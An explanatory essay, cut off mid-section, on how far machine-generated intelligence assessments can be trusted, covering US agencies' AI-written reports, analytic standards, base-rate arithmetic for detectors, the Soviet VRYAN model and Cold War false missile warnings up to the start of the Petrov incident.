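# Whether machine-generated assessments of an adversary's forces and systems can be trusted in security decisions

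## What a machine-generated threat assessment is and how officials judge one

A machine-generated assessment is a statement about the forces, facilities or systems of another state (the assessed state) whose content comes wholly or mostly from software, whether or not a person reviewed it. It can be as small as a box that an image-recognition program draws around a vehicle in a satellite photograph, or as long as several pages on a country's missile programme. Officials use these assessments to pick targets, to raise or lower the alert of their own forces and to accuse other governments, so a wrong one can do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

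How far an official should trust such a statement depends a good deal on what kind of claim it is. A software-generated report on a mobile missile launcher might contain a claim of existence (the launcher is at a particular site), a claim of capability (it can fire a missile 2,000 kilometres) and a claim of intent (its owner will fire it if a neighbour mobilises).

Someone can check a claim that something exists by flying over the site, waiting for the next satellite pass or, after a war, going there to look. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, makes this point about software that identifies enemy vehicles. Operators may not know in the moment whether an identification is right, but they can in principle verify it and retrain the model if it proves faulty.

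Claims about capability vary in how far they can be trusted. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) call for extra scrutiny of software that predicts, except in cases such as the impact point of a ballistic missile, where well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data support the answer. A missile brigade's performance in a war is harder to predict because it depends on crews, repairs, supply and orders. Few combat models without a basis in physics have ever been adequately validated, according to research that Probasco and colleagues cite.

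Claims about intent are the hardest to check. The launcher's owner may not have decided yet, so there may be no fact to find. If the attack never comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the warning may have led the owner to change course, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Pfaff writes that judgements of enemy intent "may remain contestable even after the fact". He borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data and computing power can bring closer, and mysteries, which have none. Probasco and colleagues use a coin to explain why more data does not always help. Thousands of tosses can establish that the chance of heads is 50%, but the next toss remains just as uncertain. An enemy's next move is partly uncertain in the same way.

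In practice the division is less clear. A state can put a factory underground and keep inspectors out, so a claim that the factory exists can go unchecked for years. Some intentions leave traces in a written plan or in the memory of someone who attended the meeting. *AI and expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, notes that intelligence services photograph missile sites from orbit but recruit people to learn what a foreign government is deliberating. Software has far more material to analyze in the photographs than in what those people report. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, a June 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that imagery, intercepted signals and public data suit AI because they are plentiful and measurable, and that clandestine work is harder to speed up.

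Commercial products do little to separate the different kinds of claim. Probasco and colleagues found vendors promoting single systems that map enemy units and also support planning or predict outcomes. A commander can see a vehicle's position and a guess at its owner's next move on the same screen and in the same format.

### From sensor to decision

An assessment reaches an official by a fairly standard route. A satellite, aircraft, listening post or computer network collects raw data. A person or a program picks out the items that matter, such as vehicles or voices. Analysts combine items from several sources, write up their conclusions and send the report to the official, who decides whether to act on it. Software now does part of the work at each stage between collection and decision.

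Software has been used longest for detection. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery and maps for the US government. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, a senior NGA officer, described the process in June 2026, as reported in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Image-recognition software first scans the images to help analysts know which ones to look at, and the analysts then work out what the contents mean. By NGA's own account in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, its image-recognition programme, Maven, directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time and has models that match or exceed human accuracy.

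When software chooses which images analysts review, missed detections are harder to catch than false alarms. An analyst can reject a false alarm, which is a report of something that is not there. But after a missed detection, in which the system fails to report something that is there, the analyst receives no report and perhaps nobody ever opens the image.

Further along, software filters and merges intelligence. The Cipher Brief describes a programme at the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. The programme identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts see only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. A CIA system called OSIRIS summarises public sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot.

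Software also writes finished products. In June 2025 NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was circulating intelligence that no human had touched, under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label shows whether software read the image, sent out the product, or both, and Whitworth wanted readers up to the president to know this so they could ask further questions. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said his agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggested that it might be the first intelligence report of any kind to involve no human, but it is safer to call it a first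 for the CIA, because NGA had described its own machine-generated products ten months earlier.

In these accounts, people remain involved mostly to check the software's findings. Whitworth said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a human may need to look again at what the model found. Baker said that NGA structures its analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. But a reviewer who sees only the images that software selected, and whose past labels trained it to select them, will probably miss some of the same things it misses.

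### Directive 203

American analysts have had written rules for judging intelligence since 2007. Congress ordered them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organisations, sets out the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI approved the standards again in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

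Under the directive, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. Relevant factors may include how accurate, complete and recent the information is, a human source's access and motives, and whether the adversary may be hiding things or planting false evidence. Analysts must distinguish what the intelligence shows from what they assume and what they conclude, and explain how the conclusion would change if a key assumption proved wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. For the launcher, the alternatives might be a fuel truck of similar length, an inflatable decoy, or a real launcher that left an hour after the satellite passed.

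When analysts state how likely something is, the directive requires them to use one of two fixed sets of terms, with each term tied to a range of percentages.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
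| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analytic confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how well supported a judgement is, given the amount and quality of the source material and the analyst's understanding of the subject. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might write that the vehicle is likely a launcher, and in the next sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one picture taken through haze. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have used the terms inconsistently.

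A detector's confidence score, the number a model assigns to its own output, fits neither of these categories. A score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean a 93% chance that the output is right. The score also omits most of what an analyst would weigh when judging confidence, such as whether the assessed state is known for using decoys.

Directive 203 contains no separate rules for software. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the intelligence community's directive on AI, refers back to it on analytic bias, so the older directive remains the standard. Its hardest requirement for a machine to meet is provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when it was collected and what was done to it. ODNI's *ICD 206*, the companion rules on sourcing, requires analysts to give a numbered citation wherever a judgement, an estimate, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on a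 source. Federal News Network reported that a further standard, dated December 2024, covers the citation of public and commercial data, including services that run on AI.

SC Media's October 2026 article *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that machine-written reports appear to meet these rules while defeating their purpose. A generated summary can contain the phrase "we assess with moderate confidence" even though none of its sentences can be traced to a source. Reviewers could once ask the author which source supported a judgement and why a rival explanation had been dropped, but a generated text may have no author to ask. The argument is strong for prose but weaker for an image detector, because an agency can store the picture, its date, the model version and the model's test results, and a reviewer can rerun the analysis. Practice had not settled by mid-2026. Ellis said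 that CIA analysts were still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gave them, and The Cipher Brief listed as an open question what level of confidence should accompany a machine's findings.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

A reader can badly misjudge a detection even when its provenance is perfect, usually by ignoring the base rate. The base rate is how common the thing being sought is among everything examined.

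For example, a satellite survey of a large region might be cut into 100,000 image tiles, 20 of which contain a launcher. The base rate is then 1 in 5,000. The image detector has a recall of 95%, which means it finds 95% of the real launchers. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, which means it flags one empty tile in a hundred.

- Correct reports: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000
- Precision, the share of positive reports that are correct: 19 ÷ (19 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

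An official who hears "95% recall" and assumes that any given alarm is 95% likely to be right overestimates that likelihood by a factor of about fifty. The detector is working properly, but there are so many empty tiles that false alarms from one per cent of them far outnumber the correct alarms from nearly all of the launchers.

The same detector's precision is very different in other settings. On 1,000 tiles around a known missile base that hold the same 20 launchers, it gives 19 correct reports and about 10 false ones, a precision of 66%. On a test set of 1,000 tiles with launchers and 1,000 without, its precision is 99%. A manufacturer could honestly quote the 99% figure, but a buyer could learn almost nothing from it about the detector's precision in the survey of the region.

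A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the agency checks each flagged tile for the radio signals that launchers give off, and this check has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It keeps about 17 of the 19 real launchers and about 50 of the 1,000 false alarms, so precision rises to 17 ÷ 67, or about 25%. But the agency has now missed three launchers in all, up from one.

Before any test, the odds that a tile holds a launcher are about 1 to 5,000. A flag from the image detector multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95, which raises them to about 1 to 53. A positive radio check multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which raises them to about 1 to 3. Another positive result from a check as good as the radio check would raise them to roughly 6 to 1 in favour, a probability of 86%.

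These figures assume that the radio check wrongly passes only 5% of the empty tiles that the image detector has already flagged. A 5% error rate on empty tiles in general does not guarantee that. Suppose the assessed state has set out full-size dummies with transmitters inside, and these dummies cause all of the image detector's false alarms. The radio check then passes every one of them, so the multiplier drops from 18 to 0.9 and precision ends up slightly lower than with one test. Even if only one false alarm in ten has a cause that fools both tests, precision falls from 25% to about 11%.

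| Tests applied | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector alone | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| With radio check, errors independent | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| With radio check, one false alarm in ten has a shared cause | 17 | 145 | 11% |
| With radio check, all false alarms have a shared cause | 17 | 1,000 | under 2% |

Independent corroboration means a second source of evidence that would not fail for the same reason as the first. Two programs trained on the same photographs are poor corroboration for each other, and so are two reports based on the same intercepted telephone call. An adversary that knows how the tests work has a strong incentive to make them fail together.

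A related requirement is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out to be true. If a detector is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the tiles it scores at 0.9 contain a launcher. A detector that is well calibrated on a test set where half the tiles contain launchers will give scores that are far too high in a region that has almost none. Calibration can also worsen when the landscape changes. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston and would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia. Measuring calibration requires many outputs and the right answers to them. An agency can get these for vehicles, but there are very few cases for the intentions of a particular government in a crisis, and historians still argue over many of them. A figure such as "70% likely to attack"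 therefore has little track record behind it, whether a person or a program produced it.

### Trust at home and credibility abroad

People can misuse a system even when its accuracy figures are good. Experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for other evidence. Pfaff, drawing on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, writes that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking a system that rarely fails. An analyst who gets fifty false alarms for every launcher will soon learn to doubt the detector, but may miss a false alarm if they come only once a month. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

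These are all problems for the government that owns the software. Its officials want to know whether an output is right, and they can check its provenance, the test results and any independent corroboration. The assessed state wants to know why the accusation was made. It usually knows already whether there is a launcher at the site, because the launcher would be its own, although a government does not always know what its local commanders are doing.

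A government accused on the basis of a machine-generated assessment may suspect that its rival invented the claim, since a claim based on secret software is easy to make up and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. It may instead suspect an honest error, or a pretext, in which the rival's leaders seized on a flimsy output because they wanted a reason to act. The accused government can telephone or offer an inspection if it believes the error was honest, but if it sees a pretext, it has reason to put its forces on alert, which the rival's sensors will also detect. If American forces had boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 on the basis of an AI-assisted report, as they nearly did, Beijing would have had little evidence for choosing among these explanations.

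A state cannot safely show other governments most of the evidence that persuades its own officials. The source descriptions and endnotes that American analysts must give their readers can point to secret material, and publishing a detector's test results would show the adversary which disguises work. A third country can check an accusation against images from its national technical means, the satellites and sensors a state uses to monitor other states. These help the accused state less, because if it photographs its own empty field, the accuser can reply that the launcher left the day before.

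Conversely, an inaccurate system can produce reports that the assessed state believes. A detector with 2% precision is a poor guide for its owner, but when it correctly identifies a launcher, the assessed state knows that the report is true, whatever it says in public. No one outside the accused government can recognize a claim about its intent as true in this way. A state can open a hangar to show that it is empty, but it has no comparable way to show that it isn't planning an attack.

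## The Soviet computer model that estimated the risk of an American first strike

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began running a computer model called VRYAN to warn Soviet leaders when the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model compared the overall strength of the two countries, and KGB analysts took growing Soviet weakness as a sign that an attack was more likely. It did not look for missiles in flight, which was the job of the Soviet satellites that gave a false alarm in September 1983.

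Most public knowledge of VRYAN comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government partly declassified it in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It never saw the model's individual data items, and the released text is blank in several places where the board seems to have identified its sources.

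### What the model measured

The KGB developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s. Later in the decade, the agency told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries without such a model, and the Politburo approved the idea. According to the Advisory Board, the database held 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic matters. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

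The main result was a single number for Soviet power, on a scale that fixed American power at 100.

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, by definition |
| 70 | Soviet Union safe with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Soviet Union safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | Soviet value calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

Some in the KGB at first expected the Soviet figure to rise as the country's technology improved, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45, well below the level the experts considered safe. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

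A partly blacked-out passage in the report goes further, saying that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of crossing that line. This claim needs caution because the Advisory Board also found no apparent link between the model and any military operational plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results. The board also describes the model's purpose inconsistently. Its summary says the program would warn when a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified, while the main text says it would warn of an American attack. The main text is probably more accurate, since it agrees with a 1988 US intelligence estimate that the board quotes.

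The board also believed VRYAN would have shown that, after an American surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. That figure comes from American simulations of what Soviet planners might have calculated, and nobody has shown that VRYAN produced it.

### How assumptions became numbers

The most important assumption, which KGB analysts made before using any data, was that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. VRYAN could at best measure superiority, which is a matter of capability. Any inference from that to what an American president would do rested on the analysts' assumption.

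Military and economic specialists then chose the model's elements. The Advisory Board reports that they drew on the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, which began for the Soviet Union with a surprise German invasion in 1941. Factories and manpower decided much of that war over four years, but they would matter far less in a nuclear exchange that lasted an afternoon.

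The specialists also had to decide how much weight to give each element, and this choice could greatly change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union has 90% of American strength in weapons and 30% in advanced technology and finance. If weapons carry 70% of the weight, the Soviet score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72, which is above the desirable margin. If weapons carry only 25%, the score for the same two countries is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45. VRYAN's arithmetic was certainly more complicated, but any index of this kind depends on its weights, and including 40,000 elements does not ensure that the weights are right.

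The thresholds were based on even less evidence. No nuclear-armed state had ever launched a nuclear first strike on another, so the specialists had no past cases to justify putting the start of danger at 40 rather than 30 or 55.

The Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, and it seemed to offer a scientific measure of a confusing situation. A monthly figure of 45 looks more objective than an adviser's opinion that the country is falling behind, even when the figure is based largely on such opinions.

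### Operation RYaN and its list of signs

Writers often confuse the computer model with Operation RYaN, a campaign of human spying, partly because the Advisory Board used "VRYAN" for both. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA monograph, explains that RYaN stands for the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack" and that the V in VRYAN adds the word for "surprise".

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, set out the campaign's aim in two secret speeches in March and May 1981. The National Security Archive (2018), a research organisation in Washington, published both texts from Ukrainian KGB files. Andropov told his officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. He then gave a special KGB institute until November to write instructions for the stations abroad. The institute asked for more time but did not get it. The Advisory Board reports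 that some officers in the field thought the resulting instructions were poorly conceived.

In February 1983 the KGB's London station received a list of 20 tasks. Its officers were to find out where British leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. Later instructions added slaughterhouses and post offices. In the United States, the KGB wanted to know about movements of gold on Wall Street and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. The National Security Archive judges that the more sensible tasks, which included watching missile depots, communications lines and the people who made nuclear decisions, might have given real warning of an attack.

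The Advisory Board describes how stations working from the list then sent reports that added to Moscow's alarm, which led to more requests and more reports. The London station read about a local campaign for blood donors and reported it because blood drives were on the list. In March 1984 Moscow praised the station and called that report especially interesting. The same month, the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB stations customarily left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence.

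Most of the officers who sent these reports did not believe in the danger. None of the London political officers working on the task thought an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but they kept sending whatever information fitted Moscow's view.

A blood drive is very weak evidence of a coming war unless blood drives are much more common before wars than at other times. To judge that, Moscow needed to know how often the signs appeared in ordinary weeks. The 1983 instructions could have helped, because they required a report every two weeks even when there was nothing new. But London often failed to send these reports, while items that matched the list went to Moscow as urgent news.

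It is unclear how much this material affected the computer model. The board writes that even innocuous items entered "the data base", but does not make clear whether that means VRYAN's 40,000 elements. A blood drive has no obvious place in a comparison of national strength, and economic and military figures alone could have lowered the Soviet score to 45. The spying may have made the model's results seem more urgent without changing them.

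East German records make the difference between the two systems clearer. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, published files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. They include a KGB catalogue of 292 warning signs covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. In 1986 the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch said it could cover 226 of them to some degree. Fischer found no indication that the two services had ranked the signs or given them numerical weights, and could not tell how many would have been enough to predict an attack. The board describes VRYAN as having both weights and thresholds.

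### How much did Soviet leaders rely on it?

In one partly redacted passage, the Advisory Board describes Soviet leaders as "highly dependent" on the model during the early 1980s, but two pages later it says it is "not clear" how far VRYAN drove the Politburo's thinking. The second judgement fits the evidence better. The board had reports that the results went to the Politburo every month, but it cites no meeting at which a leader changed his mind because of them.

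Other evidence for the model itself is thin. Fischer writes that the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, but his source is a 1995 newspaper article. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain before escaping there in 1985, also described a large computer model that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors. According to Schaefer and colleagues, he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. He may have meant a different program, or he may have meant the same one and been wrong about its location. The Stasi files mention Soviet efforts to use computers for RYaN, but they also record a remark by Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, that such Soviet plans were sometimes never carried out.

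The larger dispute is over the war scare of 1983, especially Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 7 to 11 November in which NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons. The Advisory Board concluded that the Soviet leadership's fear was real. During the exercise, Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter and grounded aircraft except those on intelligence flights, probably to have as many as possible ready for combat. But American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war, and the board admitted that it could not easily gauge how strong the fear was.

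The historian Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, arguing that Operation RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time of Able Archer 83 and that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact alliance watched the exercise calmly.

East German records support much of what Miles says about RYaN. On the day the exercise began, a Stasi report recorded the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, as saying that work on the problem continued but that there were no central decisions yet. The KGB created its special RYaN division, with 300 posts, only in July 1984, and East German collection began in earnest in 1985. But a month before the exercise, Kryuchkov had told Wolf that some KGB officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks, so some of the spying was under way by November 1983 even though the warning system was unfinished. Miles's point about RYaN also does not settle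 what the Politburo was learning from the computer model, which by the board's account had been running for four years.

Soviet sources provide stronger evidence that the leadership was anxious than that it expected an immediate attack. The speeches show that Andropov, who became Soviet leader in 1982, took the danger seriously. Yet in 1981 he told the Stasi's head that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." The National Security Archive collected differing recollections from officers. Viktor Yesin of the missile forces remembered a combat alert during Able Archer, though he and his colleagues knew it was a NATO exercise. Andrian Danilevich, a senior military planner, recalled great tension but no sense of immediate threat, and thought the KGB may have exaggerated the danger because it understood little about military affairs.

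Gordievsky is most reliable on the instructions he saw reaching London and the reports he saw going back. He knew much less about the Politburo. He said that RYaN was winding down by mid-1984, but according to the Stasi files it was expanding then. Both could be true if leaders were losing interest while the KGB was still hiring, and the monthly reports continued until April 1989.

American officials knew they were not about to attack, and many therefore doubted that anyone in Moscow believed they were. Two US intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. That June, William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent President Reagan a memorandum with a better way of judging Soviet sincerity. He pointed out that the Soviet Union was making sacrifices to prepare for war, such as withdrawing army help from the harvest and converting tractor plants to make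 tanks, and that a government is less likely to do this for show. American intelligence got its most important information on VRYAN only in 1987.

### Why peace could not test the model

The Advisory Board thought the main reason Soviet leaders began to reconsider in late 1984 was probably that no attack had come. But the lack of an attack was weak evidence against the model. VRYAN had indicated that the danger was growing, without predicting an attack on a given date, and that danger could have been real even though no attack followed.

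Suppose one Soviet official trusts the model and takes a score of 45 to mean a 10% chance of an American attack within a year, while a sceptic puts the chance at 1%. The first official gives a peaceful year a 90% probability and the sceptic gives it 99%, so each year of peace multiplies the odds that the first official is right by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. After five such years, the odds are still about 62% of their starting value. There is no sign that VRYAN made a claim that would have failed quickly, such as that the United States would certainly attack within a month.

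Believers in the model could also credit the Soviet response with keeping the peace. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By sometime between 1982 and 1985, they could launch within 20 minutes, which might have deterred an American government that was tempted to attack.

Even an American attack would not have proved the model right. The attack might have grown out of a crisis unrelated to the balance of strength. Or the Americans might have mistaken Soviet precautions for preparations to strike first, in which case the model would have helped to cause the war by prompting those precautions.

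Soviet officials could have checked parts of VRYAN, such as its production figures or its count of American missiles. They could also have tested how much the score depended on the weights. But they could not have learned from these checks whether an American president was more likely to attack when the score was below 40.

The Advisory Board criticised American analysts for settling on a single explanation of Soviet behaviour in 1984. It proposed that they give each possible explanation a rough probability and separately estimate the harm if the government wrongly rejected it. A Soviet official with VRYAN's monthly report would also have needed to estimate the harm from acting on a false warning, which could have started a nuclear war.

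## False missile-attack warnings and the plan to share warning data

On four well-known occasions between 1979 and 1995, American or Russian warning equipment showed what looked like the start of a nuclear attack. Unlike VRYAN's monthly score, these warnings were of missiles supposedly already in flight, so officers could check them within minutes. They had little time to do so, because a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner.

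### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The American system detected missiles by two physical signs. Satellites picked up the infrared heat of the burning motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from the Soviet interior. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, call this "dual phenomenology" and consider it an important check on ambiguous data.

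The check works because infrared sensors and radars seldom make the same mistake. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar no solid object to track. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the system reported a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. The rocket body had no burning motor, so the infrared satellites should not have confirmed a launch. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. He said afterwards that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

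Having two sensors helps much less when the rocket is real but harmless. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during training, and one seemed early in its flight as if it might land in the United States. Satellite and radar data could match completely for such a launch, but officers still had to work out where the missile was going.

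Four command posts handled missile warnings: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland. Duty officers discussed a questionable signal in a missile display conference. If it still looked like a possible threat, they brought senior commanders into a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each type of conference took place.

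| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were 3,850 display conferences in eighteen months, about seven a day, and none concerned an attack. Some followed routine adjustments to the sensors, so not all were false alarms. But real attacks were so unlikely that nearly every alarm was bound to be false. NORAD also estimated that computers or communications equipment produced a false message two or three times a year, but it kept no records of these until June 1980.

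*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive, records only a two-minute display conference that day.

### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

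Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the backup command center in Maryland falsely showed a massive Soviet strike against American nuclear forces and their command system, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war took off without him.

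Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the account a distortion. Software simulating a Soviet attack was running to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators had been unable to reproduce the exact fault in four months. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

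Officers had some doubts from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and the radar sites told the warning centre that they saw no missiles. Eight minutes after the test data appeared, NORAD concluded that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Officers could not have recognised the warning as false from its appearance, because the software was designed to imitate a real attack. A good simulation may include both satellite and radar reports, so agreement between them on a screen would not prove that an attack was real, and officers had to ask the people at the sensors.

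The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report an attack by about 250 Soviet missiles, then by 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m., while the November one came later in the morning.

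The Soviet government learned of the November alarm from the American press, if not earlier. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to President Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reports that nobody had told top American leaders at the time especially worried him. The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". The Soviet government did not know how close the United States had come to acting as if the Soviet Union had attacked.

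### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a SAC screen showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, reaching 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first signal, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 as having already landed, which officers there had reason to doubt because the Pentagon was undamaged. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described most of this sequence to President Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

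The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD continually sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff saw nothing wrong.

This explanation is probably right but may be incomplete. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Stray 2s also do not explain the 9,000 missiles that the Maryland backup briefly displayed on 28 May, or the six that the Pentagon saw on 6 June.

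Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The officers could trust that the sensors had detected nothing because the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four posts. If everything had passed through NORAD's faulty equipment, having two kinds of sensor would not have protected SAC. But the radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so SAC had no direct radar data with which to check the figure of 2,020.

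The alert continued despite disbelief in the warning. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off, because its procedures called for it once the conference began. SAC stood its crews down 33 minutes after the first signal. Three days later, NORAD ran the same computer configuration to find the fault. The false warnings reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

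Hart and Goldwater thought that starting the engines was prudent, since bombers would have only minutes to escape a real attack and could not leave on a nuclear mission without many further orders. That is a reasonable answer about American control of the bombers, but it is less reassuring about Soviet officers, who might have detected the preparations for takeoff and had no way to know about the chip. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether the two sides' alerts could set each other off, an official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

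NORAD changed the format of its test message and added a screen that showed what it was sending out. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the crews on any indication of attack. New instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. Brown also told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

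### Petrov's reasons, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking warnings from a new Soviet satellite system. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

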